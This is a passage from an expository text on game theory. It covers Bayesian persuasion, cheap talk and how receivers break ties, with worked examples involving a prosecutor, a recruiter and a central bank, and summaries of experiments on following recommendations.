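Farrell proved something close to the steering argument in 1988, in a model that Crawford summarises. One player suggests what everyone should do, and the others believe any suggestion that is consistent with everyone's rationality. If some equilibrium gives her the highest payoff she could get when all the players act rationally on reasonable beliefs about one another, she must receive that payoff. Crawford notes that few games meet this condition. The result also assumes that the others believe every reasonable suggestion, which is most of what a defender of steering needs to establish.

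Farrell's result does not involve commitment, and a speaker can sometimes get her favourite equilibrium without it. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks a firm needs done. The firm can hire her for one of the tasks or, at higher pay, as a manager who will choose between them. In one equilibrium she reveals the right task before the firm hires her, and she gets 2 while the firm gets 5. In another she reveals nothing, the firm makes her a manager, and each gets 3. Farrell and Rabin expect the second outcome. The first would survive only if the firm interpreted even "I won't tell you" as naming one of the tasks, and people who share a language do not talk that way. Sally gets her preferred equilibrium because she can make herself understood, even though the firm would be better off in the other one.

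### Recommendations from outside the game

The nearest laboratory counterpart to a committed sender's suggestion is a recommendation from someone who will not play. In van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio (1992), *Credible assignments in coordination games*, players could not communicate but received a public, non-binding suggestion of which equilibrium to play. Crawford reports that when the game had three equally good equilibria that treated both players alike, a suggestion raised coordination from 40 to 98 per cent. Players coordinated on the suggested equilibrium only 17 to 25 per cent of the time when it was inefficient, and only 16 per cent when it was unfair.

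*Common and almost common knowledge of credible assignments in a coordination game* extends the test to a stag hunt. Most players failed to reach the better equilibrium on their own, but most always reached it when someone outside the game recommended it. The recommendation was enough to overcome the risk of trying for that equilibrium, at least when both players stood to gain.

The 16 per cent for unfair suggestions is far below the 95 per cent in the battle of the sexes, where the speaker's favourite outcome was also unequal. Because the games differ, the gap can't be attributed to the speaker's identity alone. Still, the player in the battle of the sexes backed her announcement with her own next move, which an outsider cannot do. Every way of coordinating in that game also favoured someone.

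In information design theory, the designer usually recommends actions privately, so each player learns only his own recommended action. In a *correlated equilibrium*, a mediator draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and tells each player his own action, and each does best to obey if he expects the others to. Duffy and Feltovich (2010) tested such recommendations with 192 people, mostly students in Pittsburgh, in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*.

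Their subjects played Chicken, in which each of two players either holds firm or backs down. If both back down, each gets 7. If only one does, he gets 3 and the other gets 9, and if neither does, both get 0. Players who ignore the recommendations can use a mixed equilibrium, in which each holds firm with probability 2/5 and expects 5.4. The experimenters compared four sets of recommendations and told the subjects how they drew them:

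| Recommendations | Is obedience an equilibrium? | Payoff to each if both always obey | Share obeyed | Share that would match if players used the mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" | Yes | 6.33 | 73% | 53% |
| "Nash" (one holds firm, one backs down) | Yes | 6.00 | 67% | 50% |
| "Bad" | Yes | 4.80 | 54% | 48% |
| "Very good" | No | 6.80 | 60% | 58% |

Subjects mostly followed recommendations that were in equilibrium and better than what they could expect without them. They largely disregarded recommendations that were worse than that, although obeying these was also an equilibrium. They also largely disregarded recommendations with very good payoffs when obeying was not an equilibrium, since a player told to back down would gain by holding firm if the other obeyed. The subjects were evidently not just trying to please the experimenters.

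Even the good recommendations barely raised payoffs. Individual players followed them 73 per cent of the time, but both players in a pair did so only 53 per cent of the time. The average payoff was 5.44, compared with 5.39 in rounds without recommendations and 6.33 had everyone obeyed. A designer who needs everyone to comply may therefore gain far less than the individual obedience rate suggests.

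In the Nash treatment, players given the better part were less likely to obey. Those told to hold firm, for a payoff of 9, did so only 57 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for those told to back down, for a payoff of 3. Backing down is the more common choice anyway, but holding firm is also risky. A player who holds firm gets nothing if the other ignores the instruction to back down, so it is worth doing only if he is at least 60 per cent sure that the other will obey.

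Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, studied the reason for such refusals in another version of Chicken. According to Duffy and Feltovich, Cason and Sharma's subjects followed about 80 per cent of recommendations but were reluctant to follow some of them. When subjects played against robots that always followed recommendations, they played the recommended equilibrium, even if another person received the robot's earnings. This suggests that subjects had refused because they doubted the other player would follow his recommendation, not because they minded how much he earned.

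Unequal payoffs can still lead players to disobey a recommendation. *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated-equilibrium recommendations* (Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal) uses six versions of the battle of the sexes. The recommendations gave both players the same expected payoff beforehand, but one ended up with more than the other. A player who dislikes inequality enough may rationally disobey if he would get much less than the other player and would lose little by disobeying. The sender's favourite equilibrium could easily put a receiver in that position, especially when she chose it considering only her own payoff.

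The outsiders in these experiments had no stake in the outcome, whereas the sender has one and the receivers know it. Her recommendation is most likely to work when the receivers also gain from following it and each has reason to expect the others to follow it. Ebert, Kadane and colleagues observe in *Information Design in Coordination Games with Risk Dominant Equilibrium Selection* that the usual convention is to assume that players comply. The experiments support that assumption for equilibria that are good for everyone, but they give much less reason to assume compliance when the equilibrium is good mainly for the sender.

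## An indifferent receiver under full commitment

When a sender commits fully and faces a single receiver, equilibrium mainly leaves open what the receiver does when he is indifferent. This setting is the best case for the steering argument, because the sender has all the commitment power the theory allows and only one person to steer. In most such games she doesn't need to steer him, because she can break the tie with evidence, but when evidence can't break it, her commitment power doesn't help.

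### The range of equilibrium payoffs

Lipnowski and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy Microeconomics* in 2025, compare two payoffs for the sender at each belief μ:

- v(μ) is her expected payoff if the receiver, among the actions that are best for him, takes the one she likes most.
- w(μ) is her expected payoff if he takes the one she likes least.

The functions v and w are equal at any belief where he has only one best action or she is indifferent among his best actions. Let V and W be their concavifications, and let μ₀ be the prior. Then V(μ₀) is the commitment payoff, and W(μ₀) is the payoff she can reach, or at least get arbitrarily close to, when he breaks every tie against her.

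The sender's equilibrium payoffs are exactly the numbers from W(μ₀) to V(μ₀). Wu (2021), in *Sequential Bayesian Persuasion*, proved this for finitely many states, and Lipnowski and colleagues extended it to infinitely many. The proof has three parts:

1. *She cannot get more than V(μ₀).* The commitment payoff is an upper bound, as explained earlier.
2. *She cannot get less than W(μ₀).* If an equilibrium gave her less, some other experiment would give her more even with every tie going against her, and she would switch to it.
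3. *She can get anything in between.* Pick a payoff s in the range. Start with the experiment that is best for her under favourable ties and make it gradually less informative, by pulling every posterior towards the prior. At each stage, different ways of breaking ties give her different payoffs, and this set of payoffs moves without jumps. It contains V(μ₀) at the start and w(μ₀), which is no higher than W(μ₀), at the end, so at some stage it contains s. Now suppose that the receiver breaks ties so as to give her s if she chooses the experiment from that stage, and breaks them against her if she chooses any other. No other experiment can give her more than W(μ₀), so she has no reason to switch.

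The third part depends on the receiver treating the sender worse if she chooses an unexpected experiment. Wu describes this as punishment, but the receiver loses nothing by it, since he still takes an action that is best for him. The punishment therefore satisfies every requirement of perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

### The judge with two sentences

Lipnowski and colleagues illustrate the range with a judge who can acquit a defendant, sentence him to life in prison or sentence him to death. The defendant is guilty with probability 0.25. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a correct verdict, whichever sentence he imposes, and 0 otherwise. The prosecutor gets 1 for a life sentence, 0 for an acquittal and −1 for a death sentence.

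| Judge's belief in guilt | His best actions | v | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Acquit | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly 0.5 | Acquit, life or death | 1 | −1 |
| Above 0.5 | Life or death | 1 | −1 |

If the receiver breaks ties in the sender's favour, her best investigation leaves his belief at 0 half the time and at 0.5 the other half. He imposes a life sentence at 0.5, so she gets 0.5 on average. If he always chooses death when he convicts, any investigation that sometimes leads to a conviction leaves her worse off than an acquittal, so she does best to reveal nothing, which gives her 0. Her equilibrium payoff can therefore be anything from 0 to 0.5.

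In the worst equilibrium, the prosecutor expects every conviction to end in a death sentence, so she reveals nothing and the judge acquits everyone. As in the schooling example, she never sees anything that could show her she is wrong, because he never passes sentence. Other equilibria give her payoffs in between. Suppose that after her best investigation he follows a conviction with a life sentence 70 per cent of the time, and that after any other investigation he always chooses death. She then gets 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.2 and would gain nothing by switching to another investigation.

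The judge decides correctly 75 per cent of the time in each of these equilibria. In the prosecutor's worst equilibrium, the judge acquits everyone and is right about the three-quarters who are innocent. In the others, he is always right at a belief of 0 and right half the time at a belief of 0.5, which averages to 75 per cent. His own interests therefore give him no reason to choose the prosecutor's favourite equilibrium or to avoid it.

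A prosecutor who relies on the usual convention, that the judge breaks ties in her favour, can do worse than in any equilibrium. Suppose she runs the investigation that is best under that convention, but the judge imposes death whenever he convicts. Her expected payoff is then 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5, the lowest that any investigation could give her. If she thinks he will choose a life sentence with probability q when he convicts, her expected payoff from this investigation is q − 0.5. It therefore beats silence only if q is above one half, and she learns nothing about q from being able to commit to an investigation.

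### Buying the tie

In the Kamenica and Gentzkow version, where the judge can impose only one sentence, v and w differ only at the belief 0.5. The prosecutor can avoid that belief by aiming slightly above it, which barely lowers her payoff, so V and W are equal and she gets 0.6 in every equilibrium.

The prosecutor can make the judge strictly prefer to convict by giving up very few convictions, and this also determines what he does when he is indifferent, at a 0.5 probability of guilt. Suppose he acquitted in 5 per cent of the cases where her best investigation left him indifferent. She would then win convictions in 57 per cent of all cases, but could win 58.8 per cent by aiming for a belief of 0.51 instead. If he acquitted in only 1 per cent of them, she would win 59.4 per cent, but could win 59.9 per cent by aiming for 0.501. Any chance of acquittal, however small, would give her a reason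 to switch. In equilibrium he must therefore always convict when her investigation leaves him at exactly 0.5, just as the responder in the ultimatum game must accept an offer of zero.

Lipnowski and colleagues show that this holds generally. Whenever the sender's equilibrium payoff is unique, the receiver breaks ties in her favour with probability 1 after the experiment she actually chooses.

When the judge comes to decide, he has no more reason to convict than to acquit, so the prosecutor isn't steering him. We can rule out a judge who acquits when indifferent only because the prosecutor would then have no reason to leave him indifferent. This makes the result a safer guide to her payoff than to her choice of investigation. If she aimed for exactly 0.5 and the judge acquitted, she would get no convictions, whereas at 0.51 she doesn't need him to break a tie in her favour.

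### When evidence can break a tie

Lipnowski and colleagues prove that the sender's payoff is unique whenever she can make the actions she wants strictly best for the receiver in this way. The simplest version of their theorem covers games with finitely many states or finitely many actions and a prior that rules out no state. In these games, the sender gets the commitment payoff in every equilibrium if every action that is best for the receiver at some belief is his *only* best action at some other belief.

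To see why, take a belief μ at which he is indifferent, and let a be the action she wants him to take there. By assumption, a is his only best action at some other belief μ′. Expected payoffs are linear in beliefs, and a is at least as good as every alternative at μ and strictly better at μ′. It is therefore strictly better at the belief (1 − λ)μ + λμ′ for any small positive λ. In the prosecutor's game, μ is 0.5 and μ′ is 1, so λ = 0.02 gives the belief of 0.51.

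Moving the posteriors also moves their average away from the prior, so she has to adjust their probabilities to bring it back. For the prosecutor, this means reaching the higher belief 58.8 per cent of the time instead of 60. The loss from this adjustment goes to zero as λ does. It is enough for the condition to hold for the actions she wants at the beliefs she would like to create.

The two-sentence judge fails the condition because the death penalty always serves him as well as a life sentence, so a life sentence is never his only best action. The problem can also arise without such exact duplicates, as an example from Lipnowski and colleagues shows. The state θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the receiver's action a is 0 or 1, his payoff is aθ and the sender's is −a.

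Suppose the receiver is an inspector who decides whether to visit a factory. He gains 1 from a visit if the factory is breaking the rules and 0 if it isn't, and the owner loses 1 whenever he visits. The inspector strictly prefers to visit unless he is certain that there is no violation, in which case he is indifferent.

The owner would therefore like to reveal the truth. If the inspector stays away whenever he is sure that the factory is clean, she avoids half the visits and gets −0.5. If he visits anyway, she gets −1 whatever she reveals. Her equilibrium payoff can be anything from −1 to −0.5. She cannot make him strictly prefer to stay away, because he prefers to visit unless he is certain that the factory is clean, and even then he is only indifferent.

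### How often ties matter

Lipnowski and colleagues show that such games are exceptional. With finitely many states and actions, the sender's equilibrium payoff is unique for almost all payoffs the receiver could have, whatever the prior and the sender's own preferences. If the receiver's payoffs were drawn at random from a distribution with a density, ties would matter with probability zero. Mathematicians call such a property *generic*.

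This is because the condition fails only by exact coincidence. Each action has a largest possible margin over the receiver's best alternative, reached at the belief most favourable to that action. If the margin is positive, some belief makes the action his only best choice. If it is negative, he never takes the action. The problem arises only when the margin is exactly zero, as it is for staying away in the inspector's game and for each of the judge's two sentences. Lipnowski and colleagues add that, in generic finite games, every equilibrium also leads to the same actions with the same probabilities in each state.

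Many economic models have infinitely many states or actions, and for these Lipnowski and colleagues give a separate result. They call a game *ordered* if it meets the following conditions:

- States and actions are both numbers.
- Higher states make higher actions more attractive to the receiver.
- At each belief, either his payoff has a single peak as his action rises, or the sender likes one of the extremes among any set of actions at least as much as those in between.

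The last condition holds, for example, if the sender always wants a higher action. In an ordered game, a sender who wants the highest of the receiver's best actions can break the tie by making high states slightly more likely. This can fail only at the ends of the range of states, where there may be no higher or lower state to add. Her payoff is therefore unique unless the prior gives positive probability to the highest or lowest state and the receiver is indifferent when certain of it. The inspector's game is ordered, but her payoff there is not unique, because the receiver is indifferent when certain of the lowest state, which has probability one half.

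Tie-breaking is irrelevant in models where the receiver has only one best action at every belief. This is true of the cheap-talk example in the first section, where the receiver's loss is the square of the difference between the action and the state.

These results cover much of the persuasion literature, but the qualifier "generic" is less reassuring than it sounds. Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026), in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, point out that the rarity of ties under a random draw is only meaningful if payoffs come from something like a random draw. They describe two kinds of situation that naturally create the troublesome ties.

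One example is a bureaucracy with two layers. An official can approve an application, deny it or forward it to a colleague for further checks, and the applicant wants immediate approval because checks take time. The official's superiors blame him for approving applicants who should have been denied, but hardly mind if he is too strict. He therefore approves only when he is certain that the applicant is competent, and even then he would be no worse off forwarding the case.

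The other is a compromise. Suppose an official can give a prize to either of two people or toss a coin between them, and gets 1 if the more deserving one wins. If he thinks each is equally likely to be more deserving, all three options give him 0.5. At any other belief he strictly prefers to give the prize directly to one of them, so no evidence can make the coin toss strictly best. If the sender cares only about fairness and gets 1 for a coin toss and 0 otherwise, then at a prior of 0.5 her equilibrium payoff can be anything from 0 to 1. Gradwohl and colleagues also give a commercial example, in which a fund can finance an entrepreneur with shares, a loan or half of each.

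Even if real people are never exactly indifferent, the prosecutor's payoff can depend on which way a judge leans when he thinks two sentences equally just. If he leans slightly towards life in prison, she gets 0.5 in every equilibrium, and if he leans slightly towards death, she gets 0. Her payoff is unique in both cases, as the theorem predicts, but the theorem does not determine which payoff she gets. Assuming that ties are broken in her favour then amounts to assuming that his slight preference matches hers.

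### Small errors about the receiver's preferences

Gradwohl and colleagues study this problem directly by asking what happens when someone's knowledge of the receiver's payoffs is slightly wrong. In their main example, a candidate applies for a job that requires expertise, and she influences what the recruiter learns by suggesting whom he should ask for references. She is qualified with probability 0.5. She gets 0 if he rejects her, 0.1 from a short-term contract and 1 from a long-term one. His payoffs are as follows:

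| | Reject | Short-term contract | Long-term contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is unqualified | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| She is qualified | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The receiver is willing to offer a long-term contract only if he is certain that the sender is qualified, and even then he is indifferent between a long-term and a short-term contract. If he breaks ties in her favour, she arranges references that reveal whether she is qualified and gets a long-term contract half the time, for a payoff of 0.5.

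If his payoff from giving a qualified candidate a long-term contract is really a little below 0.84, he will never offer one. Her best option is then to bring his belief to 0.75, where he is just willing to offer a short-term contract. She can do this two-thirds of the time, which gives her about 0.067. Her payoff falls this far even if the error is one in a million. If his payoff is a little above 0.84, say 0.85, he strictly prefers the long-term contract once his belief passes about 0.98, and she gets about 0.51.

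The main theorem of Gradwohl and colleagues is that this sensitivity to errors and sensitivity to ties are the same thing. In any persuasion game with finitely many states and actions, the following four statements are either all true or all false:

- The sender can get the commitment payoff, or as close to it as she likes, even if every tie goes against her.
- An analyst who is slightly wrong about the receiver's payoffs will still predict the sender's payoff almost correctly.
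- A sender who is slightly unsure of his payoffs, and who maximises what she gets in the worst case, will get almost the commitment payoff.
- The same is true of a sender who minimises her greatest possible regret, meaning the gap between what she gets and what she could have got had she known his payoffs.

A tiny change in the receiver's payoffs can act as a tie-breaking rule. If the sender can only make him indifferent between the action she wants and another, a small error about his payoffs in the wrong direction will make him choose the other. A small enough error will not change his choice if she can make the action she wants strictly best for him.

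Gradwohl and colleagues also show that a game is safe exactly when some experiment that is optimal under favourable ties creates only safe beliefs. With two states, a belief is safe if at least one of the sender's favourites among the receiver's best actions meets two conditions. The action must be best for the receiver over an interval of beliefs, not just at a single point, and any duplicate of it must be equally good for the sender at that belief. With more states, the interval becomes a region with as many dimensions as the whole set of beliefs. This test is broader than Lipnowski and colleagues' because it allows duplicate actions if the sender is indifferent between them.

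It also shows how much selection a committed sender can do for herself. She can break a tie between two distinct actions in her favour if each is best over a range of beliefs, because she can move the receiver's belief slightly into the range where her preferred action is best. She can't do this when the actions are duplicates, or when the action she wants is best only at an isolated belief. Gradwohl and colleagues prove that her best payoff is W(μ₀) whether all ties go against her or only those she can break herself go her way. The usual convention, which resolves every tie in her favour, matters when it gives her ties she couldn't break herself.

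Gradwohl and colleagues prove that if the receiver's payoffs change slightly, the most the sender can get is never much above the original commitment payoff, but the job candidate example shows that it can be far below. The commitment payoff is therefore still a good upper bound when we are slightly unsure of the receiver's payoffs.

How small the errors must be depends on the game. When the recruiter's payoff from giving a qualified candidate a long-term contract is 0.85, the game counts as robust, because he strictly prefers that contract if he is sure enough that she is qualified. But an error of just over 0.01 would still cut the candidate's payoff from 0.51 to 0.067. Robust games can be arbitrarily close to the fragile one, and the closer they are, the smaller the error they can withstand. A modeller who finds that the sender's payoff is unique should therefore check how strongly the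 receiver prefers the action the sender needs.

A fragile prediction can still lead to sensible advice. Suppose the candidate doesn't know whether the recruiter would ever offer a long-term contract. To guard against the worst case, she would aim for a belief of 0.75 and get 0.067. If she lets her references reveal the truth, she gets 0.5 if he turns out to be willing and 0.05 if he doesn't. Telling the truth therefore risks less than 0.02 to gain more than 0.4. By contrast, the prosecutor facing a judge with two sentences risks 0.5 to gain 0.5 if she relies on a favourable tie.

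### Leaders and followers

The same problem arises in any Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy, such as an experiment, and a follower then responds. In a *strong Stackelberg equilibrium* the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and in a *weak* one he breaks them against her.

Suppose a tax authority announces what share of returns it will audit. A taxpayer who evades gains 1 if he is not audited and loses 3 if he is, while an honest taxpayer gets 0. At an audit rate p he expects 1 − 4p from evading, so he is indifferent at 25 per cent. The authority wants him to be honest and to audit as little as possible itself. In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, it audits 25 per cent of returns and he is honest.

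If the taxpayer evades when indifferent, the authority must set an audit rate above 25 per cent. But it could lower any such rate slightly and still keep him honest, so there is no best rate and no weak Stackelberg equilibrium. In practice this hardly matters, since a rate of 26 per cent keeps him honest at little extra cost. The prosecutor can likewise aim for 0.51. Now suppose that an honest taxpayer can file on paper or online with equal ease, and that paper returns are expensive to process. No audit rate will make him strictly prefer to file online, so the authority must hope that he chooses to, or reward him for it in some other way.

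Gradwohl and colleagues compare the ties that a committed sender can win to a selection rule that von Stengel and Zamir studied for Stackelberg games in *Leadership Games with Convex Strategy Sets* (2010). They also mention more recent work on followers who respond only approximately optimally. That work gets its robustness results by assuming the leader can make each of the follower's actions strictly best by some minimum margin. This assumption rules out the duplicates and isolated ties that cause the problem here.

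With two senders, it may be unclear whose favourite the convention should select. In Wu's main example, two established firms take turns to reveal information about a market to a firm that may enter it. The market is bad with probability 1/3. If the entrant thinks the probability of a bad market is between 1/2 and 3/4, it is equally willing to ally with either established firm, and each wants to be chosen.

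In the best equilibrium for the firm that moves first, its experiment leaves the entrant certain of a good market one-third of the time and with a belief of 1/2 otherwise. At 1/2, the entrant allies with the first firm with probability 3/5 and with the second with probability 2/5. The second firm then expects a payoff of 4 and releases no information. If the entrant always chose the first firm, the second would expect only 2 and would do better to release information of its own. It could secure almost 4 by sometimes raising the entrant's belief just above 3/4, where the entrant strictly prefers to stay out.

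The first firm averages 14/3 in this equilibrium and can get as little as 3 in others. It reaches its best outcome only if the entrant breaks the tie partly in its rival's favour. A rule that always favoured one of the two firms would exclude this equilibrium. Each firm can commit fully to its experiment, but the second firm's ability to reply limits how much the first can gain from the entrant's indifference.

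### Planning for unfavourable ties

A sender who doesn't want to rely on favourable ties can simply plan for the worst. Kitano and Yanagita (2026), in *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion*, describe a sender who is cautious in two ways. She expects ties to go against her, and she fears that the receiver will learn more than she intended, perhaps by checking her claims or consulting another expert. For each experiment σ, she has in mind a set L(σ) of more informative experiments that might take its place. She values σ by the worst of them:

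U(σ) = inf over π in L(σ) of Σ P(m) w(μₘ),

where the sum runs over the messages m of the experiment π, P(m) is the probability of a message and μₘ is the belief that it creates.

The formula follows the approach of Dworczak and Pavan's *Preparing for the Worst but Hoping for the Best* (2022). According to Kitano and Yanagita, that paper finds the experiment with the best worst-case outcome for a sender who does not know what outside information the receiver may have. Kitano and Yanagita instead ask what pattern of choices would show that a sender thinks this way. Their conditions include pessimism about ties and a requirement that the sender's fear of leaks not depend on which options the receiver has. The pessimism is part of the sender's preferences, so the model does not predict that receivers will be unhelpful.

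Guarding against leaks can lower the sender's payoff much more than guarding against ties. In the earlier prosecutor example, the judge has only one sentence available and initially believes the defendant guilty with probability 0.3. To guard against unfavourable ties, the prosecutor can aim for a belief of 0.51, which barely lowers her conviction rate, to 58.8 per cent. But she may also fear that the judge will learn something else about the case, whatever it might be. In the worst case, this splits the belief of 0.51 into certainty of guilt 2 per cent of the time and a belief just below 0.5, at which he acquits, the other 98 per cent. Her conviction rate then falls to about 1.2 per cent. A leak can hurt her less the higher the belief she aims for, and she does best to reveal the whole truth, which leaves nothing to leak and guarantees convictions in 30 per cent of cases.

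When the judge has two sentences to choose from, the prosecutor's cautious choice depends on whether he can learn about the case even if she stays silent. Kitano and Yanagita assume that he can't, because a receiver who gets no message has nothing to check. Silence then guarantees her 0, which is the best she can do when ties are broken against her. If information might leak despite her silence, the worst leak would leave his belief that the defendant is guilty at 0 half the time and at 0.5 the other half, and she would get −0.5. She would do better to reveal the truth and get −0.25, since he would then impose the death penalty only on the quarter of defendants who are guilty.

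## Partial credibility and the weakening of the argument

So far, every committed sender's experiment has run exactly as she announced. In practice, a government may pressure its statisticians, or a company may pressure a laboratory it pays. The steering argument then looks weaker, for the reason given in the second section, but how much this matters depends on what the sender would gain by choosing the equilibrium.

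### A bank that the leader may influence

The central bank example from the second section belongs to a general model, in which Lipnowski and colleagues assume the following order of events:

1. The sender publicly announces an experiment, which serves as her official report.
2. With probability χ, her credibility, the receiver gets a message that follows the announced experiment.
3. Otherwise, the sender observes the state and sends whatever message she likes.
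4. The receiver sees the announcement and the message, but not whether the sender interfered, and then acts.

The model is Bayesian persuasion when χ is 1 and cheap talk when χ is 0. The sender cares only about the receiver's action. She learns whether she can interfere only after announcing the report, though her best equilibrium payoff would be the same if she knew beforehand.

In the example, a head of state wants a firm to invest, and good and bad economies are equally likely. The firm's profits are:

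| | No investment (0) | Small investment (1) | Large investment (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good economy | 0 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Bad economy | 0 | −1/4 | −1 |

If the firm thinks the economy is good with probability μ, it expects a profit of μ − 1/4 from a small investment and 2μ − 1 from a large one. This gives the thresholds stated earlier, 1/4 for the small investment and 3/4 for the large one.

With full credibility, the leader's best report splits the firm's belief evenly between 3/4 and 1/4, which requires good news in three-quarters of good economies and one-quarter of bad ones. A leader who can interfere will always publish good news if it brings the large investment, so her interference alone produces false good news in a fraction 1 − χ of bad economies. If this fraction is at most one-quarter, she can offset it by announcing a stricter official report and still get the full-credibility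 average of 1.5.

Once χ falls below 3/4, there is too much false good news for that. It appears in at least (1 − χ)/2 of all cases, and the firm will make the large investment only if true good news is at least three times as common. At a credibility of 0.7, false good news appears in 15 cases out of 100, so the leader needs 45 cases of true good news. Her official report groups the remaining 5 good economies with 15 bad ones under a lukewarm message. The firm then believes the economy is good with probability 1/4 and makes the small investment. The report reveals the other 20 bad economies, in which the firm invests nothing. The average investment is 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.4. The same calculation gives 2χ for any credibility between 2/3 and 3/4.

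When credibility is below 2/3, even a fully revealing report could not persuade the firm to make the large investment, because there are too few good economies to supply the true good news the leader would need. She can then do no better than tell the firm nothing, which gives her an average of 1.

| Credibility | Official good news in a good economy | Official good news in a bad economy | Average investment | Firm's profit |
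|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 69% | 6% | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 67% | 0% | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 86% | 0% | 1.4 | 0.30 |
| 2/3 | 100% | 0% | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Below 2/3 | No information | No information | 1 | 0.25 |

### The capped concavification

Lipnowski and colleagues find the sender's best payoff for any such game by adapting the graph used for full commitment. A fully committed sender can average the payoffs at different beliefs along any straight line. A sender with no commitment can use only flat lines, because she would never send a message that gave her less than another would. If she cares only about the action, her best cheap-talk payoff is therefore the *quasiconcavification* of v, written v̄, which is the lowest function on or above v that never dips between two higher values.

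With partial credibility, some messages give the sender her highest equilibrium payoff, and these are the only ones she sends when she interferes. Let γ be the receiver's average belief after these favoured messages. All other messages come from the official report alone. Let κ be their total probability and β the average belief after them. The sender's best payoff is then the largest possible value of

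κ V_γ(β) + (1 − κ) v̄(γ).

Here V_γ is the concavification of v after capping v at v̄(γ). The cap is necessary because if an official message gave her more than a favoured one, she would switch to it whenever she interfered. Two constraints apply:

- The beliefs must average to the prior: κβ + (1 − κ)γ = μ₀.
- The favoured messages must include all her interference, so (1 − κ)γ(ω) ≥ (1 − χ)μ₀(ω) in every state ω.

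In the bank example, γ is 3/4 and v̄(γ) is 2. The firm never invests more than 2, so the cap has no effect. At a credibility of 0.7, the constraint for bad economies requires good news at least 60 per cent of the time. At exactly 60 per cent, the firm's average belief after the other messages is 1/8. The concavification there is 0.5, so the total is again 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.4.

The cap does matter for the job candidate of the previous section, whose recruiter will offer a long-term contract only if he is certain that she is qualified. If there is any chance that she can choose the message herself, she would send the most convincing one even when unqualified, so that message could no longer make him certain. No message can then get her more than a short-term contract, worth 0.1. Her best payoff drops from 0.5 to about 0.067 as soon as her credibility falls below 1, even if he breaks every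 tie in her favour.

### Lost trust and useful mistrust

The leader's best payoff also drops suddenly, from 4/3 to 1, when the bank's credibility falls just below 2/3. Lipnowski and colleagues call this a collapse of trust. They prove that it happens at some prior and some level of credibility in every game of this kind, unless the sender can get her highest payoff in every state by revealing it, in which case she doesn't need commitment.

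Such collapses rarely happen at full credibility. The sender's best payoff survives a slight loss of credibility at every prior only if each state is possible under some belief that gives her the highest payoff. Lipnowski and colleagues say that such a sender gets "the benefit of the doubt". The job candidate does not get it, but the leader does, because the firm will make the large investment without being certain that the economy is good.

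The firm can gain when the leader loses credibility. Under full credibility its profit is 0.25, no more than it would make without any report, because the leader tells it just enough to induce each level of investment. As credibility χ falls from 3/4 to 2/3, she has to reveal a bad economy more often to keep good news convincing, and the firm's profit rises to 1/3. The firm therefore does best at χ = 2/3, the lowest credibility at which it still trusts good news.

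Lipnowski and colleagues prove that the receiver can gain in this way, at some prior and for some loss of credibility, in almost every game where a fully credible sender would hide useful bad news. With two possible states, they say a sender hides useful bad news when her best experiment sometimes sends a message that neither reveals the state nor earns her highest payoff. The message that leaves the firm's belief at 1/4 under full credibility is an example.

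*Bayesian persuasion under partial commitment* (Min 2021) studies senders whose preferences may also depend on the state. According to Lipnowski and colleagues, Min finds that a higher probability of commitment never lowers the sender's best payoff. In the standard cheap-talk example, where the sender wants an action somewhat above the state, even a small chance of commitment makes both players strictly better off.

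### Dropping favourable selection

All these results assume that the players reach the sender's favourite equilibrium. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, by Lipnowski and colleagues, drops that assumption. It keeps the same model, with finitely many states, actions and messages, and still requires the sender to choose a report that is best for her.

With full commitment, the sender's equilibrium payoffs run from W(μ₀), the most she can secure when every tie goes against her, to V(μ₀), the commitment payoff. Their Proposition 3 shows that, for any payoff in this range and any equilibrium payoff at a lower credibility χ, the smaller of the two is an equilibrium payoff at χ and the larger lies in the full-commitment range. Losing credibility therefore cannot raise either her best or her worst equilibrium payoff.

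It seems obvious that her best payoff can't rise, and Lipnowski and colleagues prove that her worst payoff can't rise either. A sender who interferes must want to send the message she chooses. This extra requirement could eliminate some bad equilibria, but never enough to help her. After any report she might announce, the players can continue in a way that respects everyone's incentives and gives her at most W(μ₀). If she expects this after every other report, she has no reason to depart from one that gives her at least W(μ₀).

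By Proposition 4, the sender's lowest equilibrium payoff approaches W(μ₀) as credibility χ approaches 1. Suppose she announces an experiment that gives her almost W(μ₀) under full commitment when ties go against her. If she is very unlikely to interfere, each message leaves the receiver with nearly the belief she intended. A small enough change in belief cannot make any new action optimal for him, so it can't hurt her much. She can therefore secure almost W(μ₀), whatever he expects her to do when she interferes.

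When credibility is nearly full, selection matters only if it already mattered at full credibility. A prosecutor whose judge has two equally just sentences can still get anything from 0 to 0.5 when her credibility is high but imperfect. In almost every finite game, though, W(μ₀) and V(μ₀) are equal, and a sender with slightly imperfect credibility gets nearly the commitment payoff in every equilibrium. Anyone who uses the usual convention in such a game can defend it without the steering argument.

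### How near is near?

The bank example is one of these well-behaved games, and at full credibility the leader gets 1.5 in every equilibrium. Proposition 4 implies that her worst payoff stays close to 1.5 if χ is close enough to 1, but it doesn't specify how close χ has to be.

At a credibility of 2/3, the leader's equilibrium payoff depends on how the firm breaks the tie described in the second section, and it can be as low as 1. The firm also loses in that case, earning a profit of 1/4 instead of 1/3. It would like the leader to expect a large investment, but when it invests, it has no reason to prefer a large one.

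At 0.7 she can break this tie. If she announces a fully revealing report and always publishes good news when she interferes, the firm's belief after good news is about 0.77. It then strictly prefers the large investment, and she gets 1.3. By making the report a little less informative, she can get as close to 1.4 as she likes while the firm still strictly prefers to invest as she wants.

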